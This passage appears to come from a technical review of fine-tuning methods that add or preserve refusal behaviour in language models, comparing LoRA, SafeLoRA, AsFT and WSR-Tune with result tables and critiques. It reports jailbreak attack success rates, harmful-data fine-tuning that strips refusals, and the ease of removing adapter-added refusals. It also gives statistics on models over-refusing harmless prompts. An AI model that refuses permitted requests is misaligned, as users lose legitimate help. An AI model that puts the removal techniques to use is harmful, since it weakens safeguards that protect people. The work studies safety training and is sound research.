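| s1.1-7B | Full fine-tuning | 57.8 → 18.5 | 62.0 → 0.3 | 0 → 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | LoRA | 69.2 → 67.6 | 63.6 → 33.6 | 1.2 → 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | LoRA | 67.7 → 62.9 | 54.0 → 0.6 | 0.4 → 50.0 |

The studies used different models and reasoning tests, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but they support the claim that LoRA preserves most of a model's reasoning. The Llama result is the stronger evidence because that model learned to refuse almost every StrongREJECT request. It still gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests in two other tests. The LoRA models also refused nearly as many harmless prompts as the fully fine-tuned one. DirectRefusal contains only harmful requests, so a model can't learn from it when to answer.

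Comparisons of over-refusal also need models that refuse harmful requests equally well. When Lee and colleagues trained the Qwen model with LoRA on another safety dataset, STAR-1, it refused only 2.4% of the harmless prompts but answered 48% of the StrongREJECT requests harmfully. Sun and colleagues tested a version of the same model trained on STAR-1 that refused 30% of harmless XSTest prompts and answered only about 1% of StrongREJECT requests harmfully. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a version trained on STAR-1 refused 36.4% of harmless XSTest prompts.

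### Refusal training and preference training

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, October 2025) reported a similar advantage for LoRA in ordinary chat models. The study used about 4,000 jailbreak prompts in two ways. Refusal training taught the model to imitate a safe response to each prompt. Preference training used direct preference optimization (DPO) to teach it to favour the safe response over an unsafe one.

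They tried full fine-tuning on the safety data alone and on that data mixed with 12,000 general examples, but trained LoRA only on the safety data. The table shows how often two of the models gave unsafe responses to WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, and their accuracy on MATH-500, both in percent.

| Training | Data | Qwen2.5-7B: unsafe | Qwen2.5-7B: mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B: unsafe | Llama-3.1-8B: mathematics |
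|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 40.1 | 71.2 | 18.3 | 45.8 |
| Refusal, full | Safety | 0.1 | 60.4 | 0.1 | 32.6 |
| Refusal, full | Mixed | 16.3 | 61.4 | 15.3 | 42.0 |
| Refusal, LoRA | Safety | 7.8 | 70.2 | 0.5 | 45.6 |
| Preference, full | Safety | 16.0 | 66.4 | 6.5 | 45.8 |
| Preference, full | Mixed | 30.0 | 69.2 | 21.2 | 47.4 |
| Preference, LoRA | Safety | 29.4 | 71.6 | 11.2 | 46.2 |

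LoRA's best result came from refusal training on Llama. With the same data, both methods nearly eliminated unsafe responses, but LoRA preserved 13 more points of mathematics performance. On Qwen, LoRA also preserved more mathematics performance but left more unsafe responses, so some of its advantage may come from learning less.

The mixed-data rows are a less fair comparison because Mou and colleagues did not train LoRA on the mixture. The general examples in it could have changed the model's style or weakened its refusals, so LoRA's advantage over the mixed runs could come from the difference in data as well as from the restriction.

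In preference training, LoRA preserved mathematics scores but removed fewer unsafe responses than full fine-tuning on the same data. Llama kept its mathematics score under both methods, but full fine-tuning lowered its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 54.5% to 11.8%, while LoRA left it at 54.4%. Random guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%, so 11.8% suggests that the model was refusing or answering in the wrong format. The score is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge the model kept.

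The learning rates were more reasonable than in the reasoning-model study, at 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.00001 for LoRA. Mou and colleagues say that extensive experiments showed severe forgetting when the rate for full fine-tuning was too high, but they don't report a learning-rate sweep. They checked for over-refusal only by reading responses, and found that models fully fine-tuned on safety data alone often refused harmless instructions.

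### Updates perpendicular to the original weights

Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's advantage to the direction of its weight updates. LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers. But in refusal training, it generally disturbed the model's internal signals less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreak prompts, as a developer would want.

They compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with the eight strongest of the original matrix. The highest similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety in a separate subspace, where it can't interfere with the model's other abilities.

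The low similarity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. An update can also avoid the eight strongest directions and still disturb thousands of others the model uses. The proof of non-interference assumes that the update avoids every direction the original matrix acts on, but a full-rank matrix acts on all of them. Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that strong new directions unlike the original ones contributed to forgetting.

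For comparison, Mou and colleagues trained two LoRA adapters for Llama, one on 4,000 finance examples and one on 4,000 code examples. Both overlapped more with the original weights than the safety adapter did, and both reduced general performance more. Adding refusals may simply be an unusually easy task.

### Why refusal may suit a small update

Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite earlier research which found that a single direction in a model's internal signals can control refusal. A rank-1 update can write one new direction into a layer's output, so it may be enough to trigger refusals. Full fine-tuning used far more directions. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the stable rank of its updates, a measure of how many directions they use, was about 40 to 100 in most layers.

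They also offer a theory, in which a simple linear model already has one skill and must learn another. If the adapter's rank r is at least the rank r_new that the new skill requires, then

loss on the old skill ≤ C(r − r_new)/d + a small error

where C is the loss of a model that has forgotten the old skill completely, and d is the stable rank of the old skill. With four spare directions and d equal to 100, the model loses at most about 4% of C. The theory therefore favours LoRA when the new skill is simple and the old one is complex, as they argue is true of refusal and reasoning.

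In this theory, the new training data contains weak noise in the directions that the old skill uses. Full fine-tuning eventually erases the old skill because erasing it removes the effect of the noise. An adapter has too few spare directions to erase much of the old skill.

The comparison depends on training until the model stops changing. According to the theory's loss formula, the model learns the new skill at a rate proportional to the square of the signal's strength and forgets the old one at a rate proportional to the square of the noise's strength. If the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, full fine-tuning learns about a hundred times as fast as it forgets. Stopping early would then protect the old skill without a rank limit.

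Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the theory on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. They expected LoRA to do worse there because following instructions is less complex than reasoning, and it failed to give a good trade-off. But Mou and colleagues found good trade-offs in larger chat models, so model size or training settings may explain the failure just as well as the theory does.

### Preserving reasoning without a rank limit

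Changing the refusal data can reduce the safety tax without restricting the weights. Xie and colleagues suspected that models lose reasoning ability partly because they imitate another model's wording. They had s1.1-7B rewrite the DirectRefusal responses in its own words, then fully fine-tuned it on those rewrites. It scored 48.7% on reasoning and averaged 96.3% on safety, compared with 18.5% and 99.5% after training on the original responses.

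They also trained rank-16 adapters on a compressed version of the model. Training on the original responses preserved reasoning but did not improve safety, while training on the rewritten ones produced a model that scored 59.2% on reasoning and 98.7% on safety. The run with the original responses had exactly the same scores as the untrained model on five tests, so either the adapter learned almost nothing or some figures are copying errors.

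LoRA does not always preserve reasoning ability. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that LoRA training with SafeChain reduced reasoning accuracy by about 20%, even when the training data included extra reasoning examples. Lee and colleagues also used LoRA with SafeChain, but the average reasoning scores of their three DeepSeek-R1 models changed by less than four points.

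Sun and colleagues protect reasoning by adjusting each training step. They calculate one update direction that would improve safety, g_s, and another that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, meaning that g_s · g_r is negative, they replace the safety direction with

g_s − [(g_s · g_r)/‖g_r‖²]g_r

This removes the part of the safety update that directly opposes reasoning. The protection is exact only for very small steps and for the reasoning problems used in training.

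This method also mixes reasoning problems into reinforcement learning. It raised the 7-billion-weight Qwen model's average safety score from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the reasoning score fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. Preserving the reasoning score did not prevent over-refusal, however. The original model refused an average of 4.7% of harmless prompts on three tests. After training without harmless requests, it refused 47.7%. Adding such requests to the training data cut this to 22.3%.

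### Whether refusals are as easy to remove

Very little training is enough to add refusals. Xie and colleagues fully fine-tuned s1.1-7B on just ten DirectRefusal examples, and its average safety score rose from 38.3% to 89.3%. It also refused about 48% of harmless prompts, almost as many as after training on 1,000 examples. In a separate test, increasing the number of examples from 100 to 600 lowered reasoning accuracy from 56.6% to 16.4%. Much of the loss in reasoning accuracy may therefore come from training long after the model has learned to refuse.

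So few examples may be enough partly because the model had learned to refuse before its reasoning training. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* argues that reasoning training masks the original safety mechanisms without removing them. Its method restored refusals by adding adapters to only a few layers, while preserving reasoning performance.

The same evidence suggests that models lose refusals easily. The model Huang and colleagues studied had lost many of its refusals during reasoning training that was not intended to weaken safety, and later fine-tuning on other harmless data can have the same effect. Refusals added by a separate adapter are even easier to remove, because anyone with the model files can run the original model without the adapter.

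Neither Xue and Mirzasoleiman nor Mou and colleagues report fine-tuning their safety-trained models on ordinary data afterwards, so their results don't show whether refusals last longer when added with LoRA or with full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues did train Llama in three rounds, adding new kinds of jailbreak each time. Unsafe responses on WildJailbreak fell from 18.3% to 1.5%, and general performance changed little. But every round taught refusal, so this shows that developers can keep adding to the behaviour, not whether it would persist after training on something else.

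## Keeping updates away from safety-related weights

LoRA limits how many directions an update can take, but not which ones. Even a rank-1 adapter can move the weights in the direction that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. Several methods therefore restrict the direction as well. They are designed to keep fine-tuning from disturbing a "safety subspace", a set of directions in the weights on which the model's safety behaviour is assumed to depend. This often reduces harmful answers, though sometimes the model also learns much less from fine-tuning, and the directions these methods use don't seem to be specific to safety.

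### Correcting an adapter after training

The best-known of these methods, SafeLoRA, leaves training alone and edits the finished adapter. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, begin by subtracting the weights of a base model from those of the aligned chat model made from it. For each weight matrix, this gives an alignment matrix

V = W_aligned − W_base

which records everything that post-training changed, including safety. They then build a projection

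C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Multiplying an update ΔW by C keeps the part that lies in the directions V covers and removes the rest. SafeLoRA then calculates the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW to measure how much the projection changed the update's direction. SafeLoRA replaces ΔW with CΔW in layers where the similarity is below a threshold τ and keeps the original update in the others.

Suppose a layer had only two weights and post-training had changed only the first, so that V is the column (1, 0). Projecting an update of (3, 4) gives (3, 0), and the similarity between the two is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, SafeLoRA would use (3, 0), discarding the fine-tuning change to the second weight. An update of (4, 3) has a similarity of 0.8 to its projection, so SafeLoRA would keep all of it, including the change of 3 to the second weight.

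Real alignment matrices cover far more directions than this. If V has an inverse, it covers every direction, and the formula for C returns every update unchanged. Hsu and colleagues also give a faster formula, VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. This formula multiplies each part of the update by a factor that is larger in directions where post-training changed the weights more. It can therefore change the update's size as well as its direction, and it generally isn't a true projection.

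After fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, Hsu and colleagues measured an average harmfulness of 1.055 with the faster formula and 1.18 with the exact one, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5. Balancing safety and usefulness well required projecting about 11% of the layers in that model and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### Penalizing the direction during training

SafeLoRA makes an abrupt change to some layers after the model has already learned to use them together. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, instead discourage movement away from the alignment direction throughout training. They minimize

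new-task loss + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

where I is the identity matrix, so (I − C)ΔW is the part of the update that SafeLoRA would remove, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight example, an update of (3, 4) would add 16λ to the loss, and (4, 3) would add 9λ.

Yang and colleagues base this on an experiment that measured how far the weights of aligned models could move in different directions before the models became unsafe. Llama-2 stayed safe about 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along a direction learned from harmful data. The ratio was about 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2. They call this elongated region of safe weights a "narrow safety basin".

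The harmful direction was almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, but so were random directions, and models can tolerate moderate random changes to their weights. Being perpendicular to it therefore can't be what makes an update harmful. The penalty may suppress much harmless learning along with the harmful.

In the main tests, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with rank-8 LoRA on four tasks (sentiment, news classification, school mathematics and general instructions), and harmful examples made up 10% of the training data. On average, the model answered 35.5% of harmful requests unsafely after ordinary LoRA training, 14.5% after SafeLoRA and 6.9% after AsFT. The average task scores, in the same order, were 63.1%, 62.2% and 65.6%. The improvements reported in the paper's abstract, 7.60 points in safety and 3.44 in task performance, match the gaps between AsFT and SafeLoRA here.

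The benefit was much smaller when the training data contained nothing harmful. After fine-tuning on clean news-classification data, the model gave unsafe answers to 2.4% of harmful requests with ordinary LoRA and 1.6% with AsFT, with almost identical accuracy. These results are better evidence that AsFT can limit the effect of contaminated data than that it prevents ordinary fine-tuning from reducing refusals.

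### What SafeLoRA costs in accuracy

The most careful test of SafeLoRA on harmless data is the National Research Council study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, which also exposed problems with automated safety judges. It compared SafeLoRA with standard LoRA on four models and four tasks with checkable answers. The table shows two of the tasks. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful response, both in percent.

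| Task and model | LoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama 1B | 35.8 / 11.2 | 32.7 / 7.2 | 31.1 / 5.7 |
| Mathematics, Llama 8B | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 4B | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 78.1 / 6.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 8B | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 | 71.0 / 5.1 |
| Science, Llama 1B | 55.4 / 10.8 | 47.4 / 8.3 | 46.3 / 6.0 |
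| Science, Llama 8B | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Science, Qwen 4B | 75.3 / 14.2 | 76.8 / 8.3 | 76.8 / 8.3 |
| Science, Qwen 8B | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

How much accuracy was lost in making the model safer depended heavily on which checkpoint the researchers chose. On mathematics, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of the larger Llama model scored less than one point below standard LoRA and gave less than half as many harmful responses. The safest version was only 0.7 points safer but lost another 18 points of accuracy. The original model scored 45.9%, so the safest version lost most of the improvement from standard LoRA.

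The last column overstates SafeLoRA's safety because it shows the safest of many checkpoints, while the LoRA column shows the most accurate. A fairer comparison uses the most accurate checkpoint from each method. SafeLoRA was then safer than LoRA in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task, sometimes only slightly, and less accurate in 11. It made both models with eight billion weights more harmful after science training, but improved both accuracy and safety in the two Qwen models after mathematics training. A developer would have to test it on their own model and task before relying on it.

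### Whether safety has directions of its own

SafeLoRA and AsFT both assume that the alignment matrix captures something specific to safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights and found no support for it.

They fully fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics examples and, separately, on 4,000 harmful ones. They then kept only the part of each update that lay in the strongest directions of the alignment matrix or, as a control, in an equal number of random directions. If the alignment directions were specific to safety, the harmful and mathematical updates should have behaved differently.

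By size, they did not. The share of an update that survived the projection was

‖PΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

where P is the projection onto the chosen directions. This share grew steadily with the number of directions, at about the same rate for harmful, mathematical, strong and random ones. But the strong alignment directions affected behaviour more. In Llama-3.2-1B, the full updates raised mathematics accuracy from 13% to 36% and the harmfulness score from 2.80 to 4.07 out of 5. The table shows what remained when the researchers kept a quarter of the directions.

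| Directions kept | Mathematics accuracy (%) | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest alignment directions | 21 | 3.29 |
| Randomly chosen alignment directions | 16 | 3.11 |
| Directions from a random matrix | 17 | 3.05 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect in these directions, whether the model is learning mathematics or how to cause harm. Projecting a harmful update onto the alignment directions left more harm than projecting it onto random ones, even though SafeLoRA uses the same kind of projection to make updates safer. Some of SafeLoRA's benefit may therefore come from making the update smaller.

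The researchers also tried the reverse, removing the alignment directions from updates learned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. Accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing the strongest alignment directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, but it didn't reduce harmfulness any faster.

A safety subspace might still exist somewhere else in the weights. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different updates. If the columns of Q and R are perpendicular unit vectors that span two sets of k and m directions, their overlap is

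‖QᵀR‖² / min(k, m)

which is 0 when the sets are perpendicular and 1 when the smaller lies entirely inside the larger. Alignment training and harmful training change safety in opposite ways, so one would expect them to share the most directions. Instead, the harmful update overlapped most with the mathematical one. In models that the researchers had trained only for safety, the largest overlap was between the safety and mathematical updates.

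Ponkshe and colleagues found similar results when they applied the same measure to the models' internal signals, recorded for 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. Signals from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics prompts.

Several checks support these findings. The weight results also held for a model whose safety training used preference optimization instead of example answers, and no single layer separated safety from learning. In the two models tested for general knowledge, it barely changed, and both still refused few harmless prompts, so neither general damage nor excessive refusal explains the pattern.

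The evidence against a safety subspace is weaker in two places. The alignment matrix mixes safety with everything else post-training teaches. The models trained only for safety were meant to remove this problem, but that training had little effect, lowering Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat version scored 1.74. The overlap measure can also miss a useful distinction between two sets of internal signals, because they can span the same directions and still sit on opposite sides of a line, where a simple classifier would separate them easily.

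Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction in a model's internal signals can control refusals. They argue that this shows only a strong effect in one version of the model, not that the direction affects nothing else or will still control refusals after fine-tuning. Their experiments cover only linear subspaces, so a more complicated separation remains possible.

### Later attempts to protect safety

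The SafeLoRA and AsFT researchers do not appear to have published a reply. Other researchers have continued to develop similar methods, most of which use harmful prompts to decide what to protect.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) collects the signals X that enter a layer when the model processes harmful prompts. It then projects every update so that ΔWX = 0, so the layer's output for those signals doesn't change. This protects refusals without assuming that the alignment matrix represents safety. But if ordinary tasks send similar signals through the layer, as the overlap results suggest, the rule will also block some ordinary learning.

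A simpler option is to freeze individual weights. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, give each weight θ the score

|σ × ∂S/∂θ|

where S is the average safety of the model's answers to harmful prompts, as rated by a second model, and σ is an estimate of how much the weight is likely to change. Adding noise to the top 1% of weights in Llama-3-8B raised the success rate of harmful requests from 15.3% to 59.1%. Noise in a random 1% raised it only to 15.6%. When the researchers froze the critical weights, safety fell by no more than 1% over 1,000 steps of ordinary instruction training.

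### Changing the coordinates before freezing

The latest attempt, *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, October 2026), accepts that safety and ordinary learning are mixed together in a model's weights, but argues that looking at weights one at a time makes the mixture worse than it needs to be. Its method, WSR-Tune, first describes the weights in different coordinates and then freezes the ones that matter for safety.

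To find the coordinates, it runs harmful prompts paired with refusals through the model and collects the signals H that enter each matrix. The decomposition

HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ

gives a set of perpendicular input patterns, the columns of U, ordered by how strongly they appear in the safety examples. WSR-Tune rewrites the matrix as W̃ = WU. Each entry of W̃ is one output's response to one of these patterns. The method measures how sensitive the loss on the safety examples is to each entry, freezes the most sensitive 10% in each layer and trains the rest.

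A two-weight example shows how this differs from ordinary freezing. Suppose an output has weights (3, 1), and harmful prompts always send it signals in the pattern (1, 1), so its response is 3 + 1 = 4. Freezing the first weight would not protect this response, because the second could still change. Freezing the response allows both weights to change as long as their sum stays at 4. Fine-tuning could change them to (4, 0), for example, which doubles the response to the pattern (1, −1) from 2 to 4 but leaves the response to harmful prompts unchanged.

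Kim, Won and colleagues trained several chat models on school mathematics and then tested them with harmful requests, both plain and disguised by three jailbreak methods. Each cell in this table gives the average success rate of the attacks, followed by accuracy on mathematics, in percent. The second row shows results for SafeInstr, a method that adds refusal examples equal to 10% of the training data.

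| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 20.8 / 41.2 | 10.0 / 45.9 | 3.6 / 67.3 | 5.4 / 69.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, added refusals | 13.6 / 38.4 | 5.8 / 46.6 | 6.7 / 67.7 | 8.5 / 70.9 |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9 / 39.0 | 1.4 / 49.6 | 2.7 / 70.8 | 5.0 / 70.8 |
| LoRA | 25.9 / 36.2 | 21.6 / 48.6 | 3.1 / 71.2 | 12.9 / 70.7 |
| SafeLoRA | 8.3 / 31.1 | 3.6 / 42.3 | 3.2 / 73.7 | 4.9 / 69.3 |
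| AsFT (with LoRA) | 5.3 / 19.7 | 0.9 / 28.4 | 3.7 / 71.6 | 4.8 / 36.6 |
| WSR-Tune with LoRA | 7.4 / 33.5 | 3.0 / 44.8 | 3.0 / 73.5 | 5.2 / 70.8 |

WSR-Tune gave the best overall balance among the full fine-tuning methods. In the larger Llama model, it cut successful attacks from 10.0% to 1.4% and improved performance in mathematics. The gains were small in Qwen and Gemma, which had lost little safety under full fine-tuning. The LoRA version of WSR-Tune had a smaller lead over SafeLoRA, and in Gemma it was slightly less safe than SafeLoRA but more accurate.

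AsFT was very safe in three of the models, but it learned far less mathematics than ordinary LoRA. On news classification, the task that Yang and colleagues used most, its accuracy was only 1.3 points below LoRA's. The penalty may allow enough learning for an easy classification task but not for mathematics. Kim, Won and colleagues also used a learning rate six times higher than Yang and colleagues, so their results aren't directly comparable.

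In these results, low rank by itself had no consistent effect on safety. Without any added protection, rank-16 LoRA was less safe than full fine-tuning in three of the four models. On news classification the order reversed, with attack success rates in Llama-2-7B of 7.5% for LoRA and 14.5% for full fine-tuning.

Most of WSR-Tune's improvement over full fine-tuning came from choosing what to freeze by its effect on safety, rather than from the change of coordinates. Using the same rule to freeze ordinary weights in Llama-2-7B gave an attack success rate of 9.2% and a mathematics accuracy of 40.4%. The new coordinates lowered the attack success rate by another 2.3 points, but also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

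The amount frozen also made surprisingly little difference. Attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time with 1% of the entries frozen and 6.9% with 10%. Freezing a very small share of the entries may provide most of the protection. Or the new coordinates may change how the model trains, because AdamW's steps depend on the coordinates. A run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would distinguish these explanations, but the ablation doesn't include one.

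Kim, Won and colleagues also tested how well the method separates safety from mathematics by calculating how much of the signal from new examples fell in the protected coordinates. With ordinary weights, the protected part covered 32% of the signal from safety examples and 29% from mathematics. With the new coordinates, it covered 53% and 36%. The separation improved but was far from complete, as the researchers acknowledge. This result is compatible with the findings of Ponkshe and colleagues, because they tested directions taken from weight updates and protected the same ones for every output, whereas WSR-Tune chooses its directions from safety examples and can protect different ones for each output.

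### What the methods need, and the missing test of honesty

SafeLoRA requires the weights of both the aligned model and an unaligned version, but no safety data. Developers of open models often release both. If only the aligned model is available, a developer can make an unaligned version by fine-tuning it on harmful examples, which Hsu and colleagues found worked almost as well. AsFT normally requires the same pair of models. One variant instead estimates a harmful direction from harmful data, but it was less effective. On average, 9.0% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 3.2% for standard AsFT and 14.8% for ordinary training.

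The only model WSR-Tune needs is the aligned one, but it also needs a set of harmful prompts with refusals. It worked about as well when it used a tenth of this data to choose which entries to freeze. Finding the coordinates for Llama-2-7B took under ten minutes on one GPU, compared with 39 minutes for the fine-tuning itself. The method from Qi, Wu and colleagues needs harmful prompts and a judge model whose ratings it can trace back to individual weights.

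The published tests of SafeLoRA, AsFT and WSR-Tune described here measured harmful answers and task performance, but not truthfulness, calibration or willingness to admit ignorance. The nearest equivalent for honesty is the method of Shi and colleagues, which restores honesty-critical neurons after fine-tuning. An alignment matrix contains whatever the model learned about honesty in post-training, so SafeLoRA might preserve some of it, but there is little reason to count on that, given the evidence that the matrix's directions serve general learning. WSR-Tune could use examples of honest answers in place of refusals, but they would have to include questions the model can answer as well as ones it can't. Otherwise, the method might only protect a habit of saying "I don't know".
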